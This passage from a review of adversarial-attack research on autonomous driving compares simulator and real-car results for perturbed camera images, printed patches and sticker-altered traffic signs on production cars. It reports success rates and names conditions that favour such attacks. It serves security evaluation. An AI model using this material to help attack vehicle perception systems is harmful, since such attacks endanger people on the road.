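The simulator tests somewhat underestimated the harm from image corruptions. The total number of failures was similar, but the car left the track without recovering on 191 laps in reality and 152 in the simulator. The tests overestimated the harm from the attack. Of 32 simulated failures, 22 also happened on the real car, and no setting had a worse result on the real car than in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images weakens the attack, while a simulator's clean images are easier to exploit.

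Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten failures that didn't carry over. DAVE-2, the design that patch researchers use most, failed under every attack, both in the simulator and on the real car, with the worst possible severity score. The attack may still have been weaker on the real car, but with every score already at the maximum, the results would not reflect it.

Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test attacks in a simulator alone. Testing 36 settings for one lap each is limited evidence for this, especially as the simulated and real cars used separately trained networks. The conclusion also doesn't extend to patches, because the program added the perturbation to the images after the camera had recorded them, so printing, light and viewing angle couldn't weaken the attack. A simulator that leaves these out would probably overestimate the effect of a printed patch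 by more than it would the effect of this digital attack.

The study gives another reason to distrust angle errors. In undisturbed driving, the steering angles of the real and simulated cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions, but the cars followed different paths.

### The same network in four set-ups

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate training by training one DAVE-2 network on real images and having it steer a small car around obstacles in four set-ups. Two of these mix simulation and reality. In one, a real car moves across the floor while the network sees only simulated images of its position. In the other, known as mixed reality, the network sees real images with virtual obstacles added. The table shows how many drives ended in a collision or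 off the road.

| Set-up | Easy layout | Hard layout | Unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated images | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tested |
| Real car, mixed images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Real car, real images | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator showed failures in the hard layout that didn't occur with the real car and real images, and it missed problems that did occur in the unfamiliar room. Using a real car with simulated images didn't correct this, although it almost eliminated the errors in how the car moved. One such error in the simulator was a left turn with a radius 0.81 metres too small, against a real radius of 1.79 metres. The simulated failures in the hard layout therefore came from the images, not from the simulated motors and tyres. The network had never trained on simulated images, which probably made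 this worse.

None of these tests used a patch, but mixed reality would be a good way to test one. Researchers could digitally insert a patch into the live camera images from a moving car, then print the same patch and drive past it. Any difference between the two results would come mainly from printing, lighting and the camera.

### A patch on a phone

*Beyond Crash* includes a physical test in which patches changed a car's steering in a closed loop. A Donkey Car steered by TCP, an agent from the CARLA leaderboard, followed another small car with a phone on its back in two indoor settings. The Donkey Car was always instructed to go straight, and without a patch its average steering stayed within 1.4° of straight ahead. In one setting, a patch for left turns moved the average to 20.5° left, and a patch for right turns moved it to 13.1° right. In the other, a patch for right turns moved it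 to 10.0° right.

Because the reactions were opposite, the mere presence of a phone is unlikely to have caused them. However, the comparison drives had no patch, and an ordinary picture on the phone would have been a better control. If the front car turned too, the victim may also have partly followed it. In the CARLA leaderboard study, GPS rules had kept TCP in its lane, and an indoor test with a fixed instruction to go straight probably doesn't trigger those rules.

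Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that a physical test on a scaled car doesn't by itself show that the result transfers to a full-size one. The phone was also close to the camera and out of the sun, conditions much more favorable to a patch than those on a roadside billboard.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Attacks on cars that people can buy have mostly targeted traffic-sign recognition. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got less alarming results from a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four recent production cars at 5 miles an hour past stop signs and speed-limit signs altered with stickers. They had designed the stickers using publicly available neural networks,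 because the manufacturers' networks are secret.

Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. In 28 of them, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, which used stop signs and the same car, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when the attacks were moved from one network to another.

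Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

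Their own results don't fit this explanation well, though. All six attacks on the one car without such a memory failed, and the two successful attacks were on a car that does remember stop signs. Differences between the public networks and those in the cars may matter more.

These results are only indirect evidence about steering, because Wang and colleagues recorded which sign appeared on the car's display, and no car steered in response. Memory protects a car against hidden signs because one correct detection is enough, but a steering network must produce a new command for every image, and its errors can add up. On the other hand, a sticker covers part of the sign that the system has to recognise, while a billboard is beside the road that a steering network follows. The stickers were also black-box attacks, so their low success rate doesn't show how well production cars would resist a white-box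 attack.

The warning about testing parts in isolation does carry over to a real car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research which found that attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects could still have no effect on the complete driving system.

### Has a patch steered a full-size car?

None of the closest tests put a physical patch in front of a car that steered itself. Zhou and colleagues used a real printed billboard, but a person drove the car. Kong and colleagues also used a real poster, and their driver copied the network's errors by hand. Sato and colleagues' Toyota steered itself into cardboard boxes, but there was no patch on the road.

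In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), a real car running OpenPilot drove into a mock vehicle made of plastic pipe after the researchers used software to insert a patch into the camera frames. The patch affected the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead, not the steering.

None of these tests shows a physical patch steering a full-size car in a closed loop, though someone may have done it. Manufacturers may have unpublished tests, and these few papers don't amount to a systematic search of published road tests. Lane-keeping systems would be a good place to start such a search, because *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* cites *Too Good to Be Safe*, a 2021 paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues, as an attack on lane detection.
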